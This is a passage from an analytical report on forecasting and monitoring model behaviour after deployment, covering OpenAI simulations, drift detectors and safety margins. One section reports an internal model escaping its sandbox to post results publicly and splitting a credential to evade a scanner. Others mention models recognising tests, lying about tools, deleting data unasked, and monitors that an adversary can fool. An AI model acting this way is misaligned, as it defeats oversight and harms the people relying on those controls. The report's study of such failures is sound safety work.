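The independence assumption could easily fail, because one user with many sums to do might produce all three cases. Rechecking after every batch, or checking 20 categories at once, also raises the chance of a false alarm, though the sequential tests used for classifiers can control this.

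A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI already knows its forecasts can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the developer allows for a tenfold underestimate, it has to test against a rate of 17 per 100,000. At that rate, at least three cases would occur in 10,000 conversations 24% of the time. For evidence as strong as before, the developer would need about 32 cases in 100,000 conversations. A popular chatbot has that many conversations quickly, but the developer would have to grade ten times as many.

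The rule would also miss any deterioration that the simulation had predicted. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, but the forecast was almost exactly right, so there was no discrepancy to detect. A developer therefore needs a limit on the rate itself as well. Rolling back to an earlier model can also make some behaviour worse. Returning to GPT-5.2 would have cut calculator hacking by about two thirds but raised needless requests for confirmation from 17.6 to 45 per 100,000 replies.

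### What OpenAI does with the forecasts

OpenAI says the simulations have informed its release decisions. However, its announcement, the paper and the forecasting sections of the GPT-5.6 report do not specify how large a forecast error would delay a release or trigger a rollback.

The GPT-5.6 report shows how much is left to judgement. The simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged that the model still met its "safety bar" but gave no number for that bar. In simulated coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, more often did things that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real use inside OpenAI found increases of a similar size, which supports the forecast. OpenAI released the model, noting that such actions were still rare and advising users to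 supervise it.

Some forecasts were never properly tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated in April that about 56 in 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy, and called the method "still experimental". By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison with the actual rates infeasible. It says it will prioritise making such checks possible in future, and a rule based on forecast error could not work without them.

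Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. According to Transformer, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra recognised Apollo's tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

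### Pausing a model after it misbehaved

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work on a problem for very long periods without supervision. While a limited group of employees was using it under monitoring, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI withdrew it.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the software that was supposed to keep it off the internet, found one and posted the results publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two pieces and reassembled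 them later, steps that could each look harmless on their own.

OpenAI stopped all access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access under monitoring, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

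Unlike HAC-UCB's permanent switch, this was a stop followed by a cautious return. The evidence for returning is modest. OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed or what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught. The replays covered only failures OpenAI already knew about, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in them.

Forecast errors triggered neither this pause nor the measures OpenAI took in August, when it also paused some training, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the added urgency to a security incident involving the company Hugging Face and to early signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities.

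### Failures too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI says that its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. But a billion conversations in real use would contain about 100 such failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to forecast failures that did not occur in testing. A model's replies vary, so a request that gets a safe reply on the first attempt may get a dangerous one on the thousandth. In the paper, a request's elicitation probability, $p$, is the probability that it gets a bad reply. It can be estimated by sampling many replies, or calculated directly if the bad reply is a specific sentence.

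Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest values of $p$. The researchers found that $-\log p$ for these requests tends to follow a power law, shrinking by a roughly constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. They fit this relation to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extended it. In the made-up example below, the developer measures the first two rows and extrapolates the others.

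| Number of requests | $-\log p$ for the riskiest | Probability of a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

A test of this method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

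These tests mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and searched them for key words. They forecast whether the riskiest request would get a bad reply more than half the time, and 75% of these forecasts were correct.

The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model. Jones and colleagues suggest also using the method after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability so far and forecasting how much longer the model can run at low risk. This could warn a developer before the first failure, whereas the three-case rule can be applied only after failures have happened.

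### Developers grade their own forecasts

OpenAI built the models, made the forecasts, chose the grader and holds the conversations that show whether the forecasts were right. The grader is also an OpenAI model, and using it both before and after release can hide its mistakes. If it misses half the lies in the simulation and half in real use, the forecast will match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high. Detecting some kinds of misbehaviour also depends on reading the model's written reasoning. If a model learned to hide its intentions there, both the forecast and the measured rate would fall.

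The public registration limited how far the researchers could adjust their forecasts to fit the results, and they published corrections that weakened their own case. But outsiders cannot repeat the measurements because the conversations are private.

Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a partial substitute for OpenAI's recent data. Forecasts using 100,000 WildChat conversations had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's data. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. An outside auditor could use WildChat to make independent forecasts, but would still need the developer's own figures to check them.

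## Monitors that never see the outcome

OpenAI could start comparing its forecasts with real conversations a week after release. Other operators wait far longer. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), investigators may need 30 to 180 days to establish whether a payment was fraudulent, and lenders may need 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower defaults. In the meantime, many operators monitor the inputs or quantities computed from them, such as the model's confidence in each forecast. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes monitoring how much each input contributes to the forecasts.

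### Why inputs alone cannot reveal a concept shift

In the earlier example of concept shift, higher rents made defaults more common but left the applications unchanged. A monitor that uses only the applications has to decide from them whether to raise an alarm. Write $P_0$ for probabilities before the rise in rents and $P_1$ for probabilities after it. The applications have the same distribution in both cases, so

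$$P_1(\text{alarm}) = P_0(\text{alarm}).$$

The left side is the chance of detecting the shift, and the right side is the false alarm rate. A lender that accepts a 5% false alarm rate therefore has a 5% chance of detecting the shift, the same as if it ignored the applications and raised alarms at random 5% of the time. More applications don't help, because the argument applies to a year's applications as well as to a single one. The argument also covers the model's confidence, the contribution of each input and any disagreement between several fixed models, because the lender computes all of these from the inputs.

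If the inputs change too, the limit depends on how much they change. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. An alarm is an event, so $P_1(\text{alarm})$ can exceed $P_0(\text{alarm})$ by at most this distance. It follows that

$$P_0(\text{alarm}) + P_1(\text{no alarm}) \ge 1 - \text{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

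The left side is the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of missing the shift. The best possible test reaches this limit by raising an alarm whenever the data are more probable under $P_1$ than under $P_0$.

For example, suppose the share of self-employed applicants rises from 2% to 37.5%, and the lender looks at ten applications. The best test raises an alarm if at least two of the ten are from self-employed people. It has a 1.6% chance of a false alarm and a 6.4% chance of missing the shift, a total of 8%. After the rise in rents, the total is at least 100%, however many applications the lender looks at.

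Shifts that leave the inputs unchanged may be rare. Oda found that every documented change in one benchmark affected both the inputs and their relation to outcomes, and an input monitor can detect the change in the inputs. But its alarm is evidence only that the inputs changed, because it would have been just as likely if their relation to outcomes had stayed the same.

### A million loans with altered outcomes

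Solozobov tested four monitors of this kind on 1.37 million loans from the online lender Lending Club, made between 2008 and 2018. A simple model, trained on the 2008 loans, forecast defaults in each later year. Three monitors measured how far the forecasts, the inputs and the model's confidence had shifted since 2008, and the fourth measured how uncertain the forecasts were.

To imitate a pure concept shift, Solozobov flipped the recorded outcomes of some loans, turning defaults into repayments and vice versa. The share of loans flipped rose from 3% in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards. Other versions of the data had random noise added to three inputs, including income. The table shows the results for 2013.

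| Version of the 2013 loans | Shift in forecasts | Shift in inputs | Uncertainty | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| 25% of outcomes flipped | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise added to inputs | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Noise added and 20% of outcomes flipped | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |

Flipping outcomes changed none of the measures in any year. This was guaranteed, because the monitors do not use outcomes. Solozobov presents the result as a structural check that no outcomes had leaked into the monitors.

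For the unaltered loans, the combined alarm reached its highest level, "critical", in 2011 and stayed there through 2018. The default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017, but the study did not measure whether the model's forecasts became less accurate. A lender relying on these monitors would have had a critical alarm for eight years without knowing whether it mattered. The test was deliberately hard, since few lenders would use the same model for a decade without retraining it.

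The noise raised two of the measures in 2013 but lowered the other two. Solozobov argues that the individual measures can distinguish added damage from natural drift, but this relies on comparing the data with and without the noise, and a real lender has only one version of its data.

### Uncertain forecasts in a changing market

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty about individual forecasts could reveal that the model as a whole had stopped working. The model ranked up to 100 AI-exposed US stocks by their expected returns, mainly over the next 20 trading days. The study simulated monthly retraining from February 2016 to February 2025. A second model, trained on past errors, forecast how far each stock would end up from its predicted rank.

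The second model was somewhat useful for individual stocks. Its forecasts had a correlation of about 0.19 with the actual errors, and the average actual error rose steadily from the fifth of stocks with the lowest forecast error to the fifth with the highest.

It hardly helped to identify bad days, when the whole ranking had no correlation with later returns or a negative one. Over 1,865 days, if you compared a bad day with a good day, the average forecast error was higher on the bad day about 55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In the final 84 days the figure was 75%, but the 20-day returns overlap so much that this period contains roughly as much information as four independent observations.

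The stocks' scores also tend to move together, so averaging them removes only part of the noise, as with the lender's correlated defaults. The experiment cannot separate this problem from the limit on detecting concept shift. Another function of the inputs might have done better.

In a comparison using batches of 10,000 photographs, the same kind of average scored 95.5% at identifying the batches on which a classifier failed because the images were corrupted. When Sanderink changed only the labels, the average scored exactly 50%, as the proof implies.

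Sanderink's alternative is an index based mainly on the ranking's past performance. It scored 72%, but on the latest completed result. Results are similar from one day to the next, so an average of past results easily matches the latest one. The index scored 52% at forecasting whether the current day's ranking would fail, no better than the average forecast error. That outcome would not be known for another 20 days.

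The strategy stopped trading on the 47% of days when this index was low, and it also took smaller positions in volatile or uncertain stocks. In simulated trading, these changes lowered its Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) from 2.73 to 1.88, and reduced the largest loss in the crisis periods only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

Partial outcomes may be more useful. A monitor that used the first five days of each 20-day return raised alarms a median of 25 trading days earlier than one that used a slow average of complete results. The lender could similarly record which borrowers miss a payment in the first three months. It would have to check every loan at the same age, and assume that early missed payments still predict default as well as they used to.

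### Shifts that outcomes do not reveal either

A monitor that uses outcomes can still miss a large shift, because it usually reduces each case to a single score. Conformal monitors such as WATCH compute p-values from these scores and bet that the p-values are not uniform. If a shift leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, the p-values stay uniform and no betting strategy can detect the shift.

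*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs an extreme example. An input $x$ and an outcome $y$ are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5, so the best forecast of $y$ is $x/2$. The score is the probability density of the outcome given the input, which depends only on the size of the error, $|y - x/2|$.

After 10,000 observations, the mean of $x$ jumps to 20 and the mean of $y$ to 10. The average forecast also rises to 10, so the errors have the same distribution as before. In a simulation, the bettor's wealth did not grow after the jump. When both means rose only to 2, the average forecast rose to 1, half as far as the average outcome, and the bettor's wealth passed $10^{255}$.

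The larger shift is a pure covariate shift. The forecasts stay as accurate as before, although anyone who looked at the inputs would notice the shift immediately.

*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, October 2026) proves a more general result. When observations are independent and the score is fixed, no conformal monitor using that score can detect a shift that preserves the score's distribution, even though some of these shifts are harmful.

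Suppose a hospital's forecasts of how long patients will stay are too high as often as they are too low, and the monitor's score is the absolute error. If every patient later began to stay longer than forecast, but the sizes of the errors kept the same distribution, the p-values would stay uniform. The nine errors in the earlier example of hospital stays average 1.4 days, so 100 patients would need about 140 more bed-days than forecast. A monitor that recorded whether each error was positive or negative would detect the problem quickly.

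The size of the hidden part can be calculated. Let $D$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and let $P_S$ and $T_S$ be the distributions of the score before and after a shift from $P$ to $T$. Then

$$D(P \,\|\, T) = D(P_S \,\|\, T_S) + E\big[D(P(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, T(\cdot \mid s))\big],$$

where the average is over the old distribution of scores. The monitor can detect only the first term on the right. The other term measures how much the cases with a given score $s$ have changed. It disappears if the score is the ratio of the new probability density to the old one, but an operator can calculate that ratio only by knowing the shift in advance.

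The paper demonstrates the problem using a handwritten-digit classifier that was right 92.6% of the time. The score was the classifier's confidence in its preferred answer. Hallberg Szabadváry replaced each digit in a test stream with a handwritten letter, picked at random from the five whose scores were closest to the digit's. The monitor raised no alarm, although the classifier was necessarily wrong about every letter. The monitor quickly detected letters chosen without regard to the score. Waiting for the true labels would not have helped unless the operator also changed the score, because this score does not use them.

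Someone who knows the score could create such a stream deliberately. Running several monitors with different scores makes this harder, but each then needs a stricter threshold to keep the total false alarm rate the same, which delays detection. Updating the score as data arrive would also change which shifts the monitor cannot detect, though Hallberg Szabadváry considers it speculative that this makes monitors more robust.

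### Estimating the errors

Operators who cannot get outcomes in time can still draw conclusions if they assume something about how the relation between inputs and outcomes may change. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, extended the monitor by Podkopaev and Ramdas in this way:

1. They train a second model on labelled data to estimate the first model's error on each case.
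2. On other labelled data, they choose what counts as a high error and an estimate above which to flag a case. At most 20% of the flagged cases may turn out to have low errors.
3. After deployment, they use a confidence sequence to monitor the share of flagged cases, and raise an alarm when it has risen by more than chance and a chosen tolerance can explain.

Suppose 20% of the labelled cases have high errors. The second model flags 15% of all cases, of which 12 points have high errors and 3 points do not. After deployment, the flagged share rises to 30%. If false flags still make up no more than 3% of all cases, at least 27% of cases must now have high errors. In general,

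$$P_t(\text{high error}) \ge P_t(\text{flagged}) - P_0(\text{flagged, low error}),$$

where $P_0$ refers to the labelled data and $P_t$ to the average over the cases since deployment.

The method assumes that false flags do not become more common. This would fail if many new cases looked difficult but the model handled them well, and nobody can check that without outcomes. Even if the assumption holds, it only limits false alarms. In the rising-rents example, the inputs stay the same, so the flagged share stays at 15% and the monitor misses the extra defaults.

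The researchers tested the method on about 7,300 simulated shifts in four datasets. They created the shifts by removing most members of certain groups from the training data and restoring them after deployment. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When it used the average estimated error instead, it detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error estimates themselves were poor, explaining at most about a quarter of the variation in the true errors, so picking out the worst cases may require less accuracy than estimating the average.

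Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained models on one state's 2014 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm was therefore good evidence of harm, but the absence of one was only weak evidence that a shift was harmless.

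### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

Another approach is to reproduce the observed change on old cases whose outcomes are known. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models such as one that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service.

The same change in the inputs can have different causes. If the records show less listening, subscribers may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or a failed join between two database tables may have replaced their listening counts with zeros, with no change in their behaviour. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of departing subscribers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. The table shows the average error of three estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

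| What actually changed | Assuming no effect on the score | Assuming that subscribers changed | Assuming that only the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their listening data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each assumption worked well when it was true, but when it was false, it made the estimate worse than assuming no effect. When both things changed, assuming no effect gave the best of the three estimates.

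Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two changes separately. They first damage the old records in the way the fault damaged the current ones, for example by deleting ages at the rate they are now missing. They then give more weight to old subscribers who resemble the current ones on variables that the fault did not affect. Finally, they run the model on the altered records and compare its forecasts with the known outcomes.

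In tests with missing data, the method's estimates of the subscriber model's accuracy were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 points for weighting alone and 13.5 points for assuming that accuracy had not changed. But for the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing data, assuming no change was slightly better than using the method.

The method needs old cases that are similar to the current ones and whose faults have been identified. It also assumes that subscribers who match on the chosen variables have the same distribution of other inputs and outcomes as before, and therefore that no concept shift has occurred.

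In one example, the researchers introduced five faults into the subscriber data over 12 weeks, with outcomes arriving after 37 days. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply and the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled, but the estimate did not reflect this. The fall also occurred without the added faults, and its cause is unknown. An operator relying on the estimate would have had no reason to use a fallback rule until the outcomes arrived.

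The estimates were more useful for choosing repairs. In week 6, a failed join affected many records, but fixing it would have helped little. Correcting a table of payment types would have helped most. In week 12, restoring up-to-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score. In both weeks, making a rule more cautious in proportion to the number of damaged records would have been a poor response.

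### How much undetected shift to allow for

Every monitor misses some shifts, and late outcomes delay the detection of others. A decision rule can allow for these shifts by keeping a safety margin even when the monitor has raised no alarm, but it is difficult to decide how large the margin should be.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent studied this problem for decision makers who do not fully trust their own model of the economy. Their approach is to choose a policy that still works reasonably well under other models that the available data cannot easily distinguish from the preferred one. They measure this difficulty by the detection-error probability. Suppose a statistician has to decide which of two models produced the data, and each is equally likely beforehand. The detection-error probability is the chance that the best possible test picks the wrong one:

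$$\tfrac12 P_0(\text{choose model 1}) + \tfrac12 P_1(\text{choose model 0}) = \tfrac12\big(1 - \text{TV}(P_0, P_1)\big).$$

This is half the smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities in the earlier limit. It is 50% if the data cannot distinguish the models at all, and close to zero if the data can almost always distinguish them.

For example, suppose a forecast error has a variance of 1, and its mean is either 0 or $\delta$. With $n$ independent observations, the best test checks whether their average is above $\delta/2$. The average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so the probability of choosing wrongly is

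$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt n\,\delta}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With 100 observations, this equals 20% when $5\delta = 0.84$, so $\delta$ is about 0.17 standard deviations. A decision maker who uses 20% as the cut-off should therefore choose a rule that can withstand any shift in the mean of up to 0.17. The next table shows how the result depends on the number of observations and on the cut-off.

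| Observations | Shift to withstand, 20% cut-off | Shift to withstand, 10% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 1,600 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The lender can apply the same reasoning. Suppose it has 2,000 completed loans with a forecast default rate of 4%, and defaults are independent. At the 20% cut-off, a true rate of up to about 4.8% is hard to distinguish from 4%. If the forecasts are off by the same proportion for every borrower, the lender should multiply them by about 1.2, which is equivalent to lowering its 5% threshold to 4.2%. With 8,000 completed loans, it would only need to lower the threshold to about 4.6%.

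This calculation works only because the lender has outcomes. If it had only applications, a pure concept shift would have a detection-error probability of 50%, however large the shift. A rule designed to withstand every such shift would have to allow for all borrowers defaulting, so the lender would have to stop lending. An operator without outcomes therefore needs some other bound on how much the relation between inputs and outcomes could have changed.

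The outcomes also have to be recent. If they take a year to arrive, the lender's 2,000 completed loans contain no evidence about changes during that year. The lender could use past changes in risk to estimate how much it might have changed. In Solozobov's data, the default rate never rose by more than 4 percentage points from one year to the next, although part of that change may have come from a different mix of borrowers. But ten years of data may not include a severe recession.

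### The cost of constant caution

The main objection to a permanent margin is that the operator pays for it every day, even when nothing has shifted. Suppose a margin costs the lender 1% of its annual profit and prevents a loss of 10% of annual profit each time an undetected shift occurs. The margin is worth having only if such shifts occur more than once in ten years on average. The lender probably doesn't know how often they occur, and can't learn this from the detection-error probability, which measures how hard a shift is to detect, not how likely it is.

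The cut-off is also a matter of judgement, since no theorem determines whether 20% or 10% is right. Moving from 20% to 10% makes the shift the rule must withstand about 50% larger. The method also leaves out shifts large enough to detect easily, though these can do a lot of damage before the alarm. An operator who expects an occasional large shift may need a bigger margin than one based on the table, while an operator whose conditions rarely change may need almost none.

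In its defence, the method makes the judgement explicit, ties the margin to the amount of evidence, and lets the operator compare the cost of caution with the cost of collecting more outcomes. A company that screens payments for fraud could investigate a random sample straight away instead of waiting for customers to complain. Increasing the sample from 100 payments to 400 would halve the shift that its rule had to withstand. If the 300 extra investigations cost less than blocking honest payments under the larger margin, the company should do them and reduce the margin.
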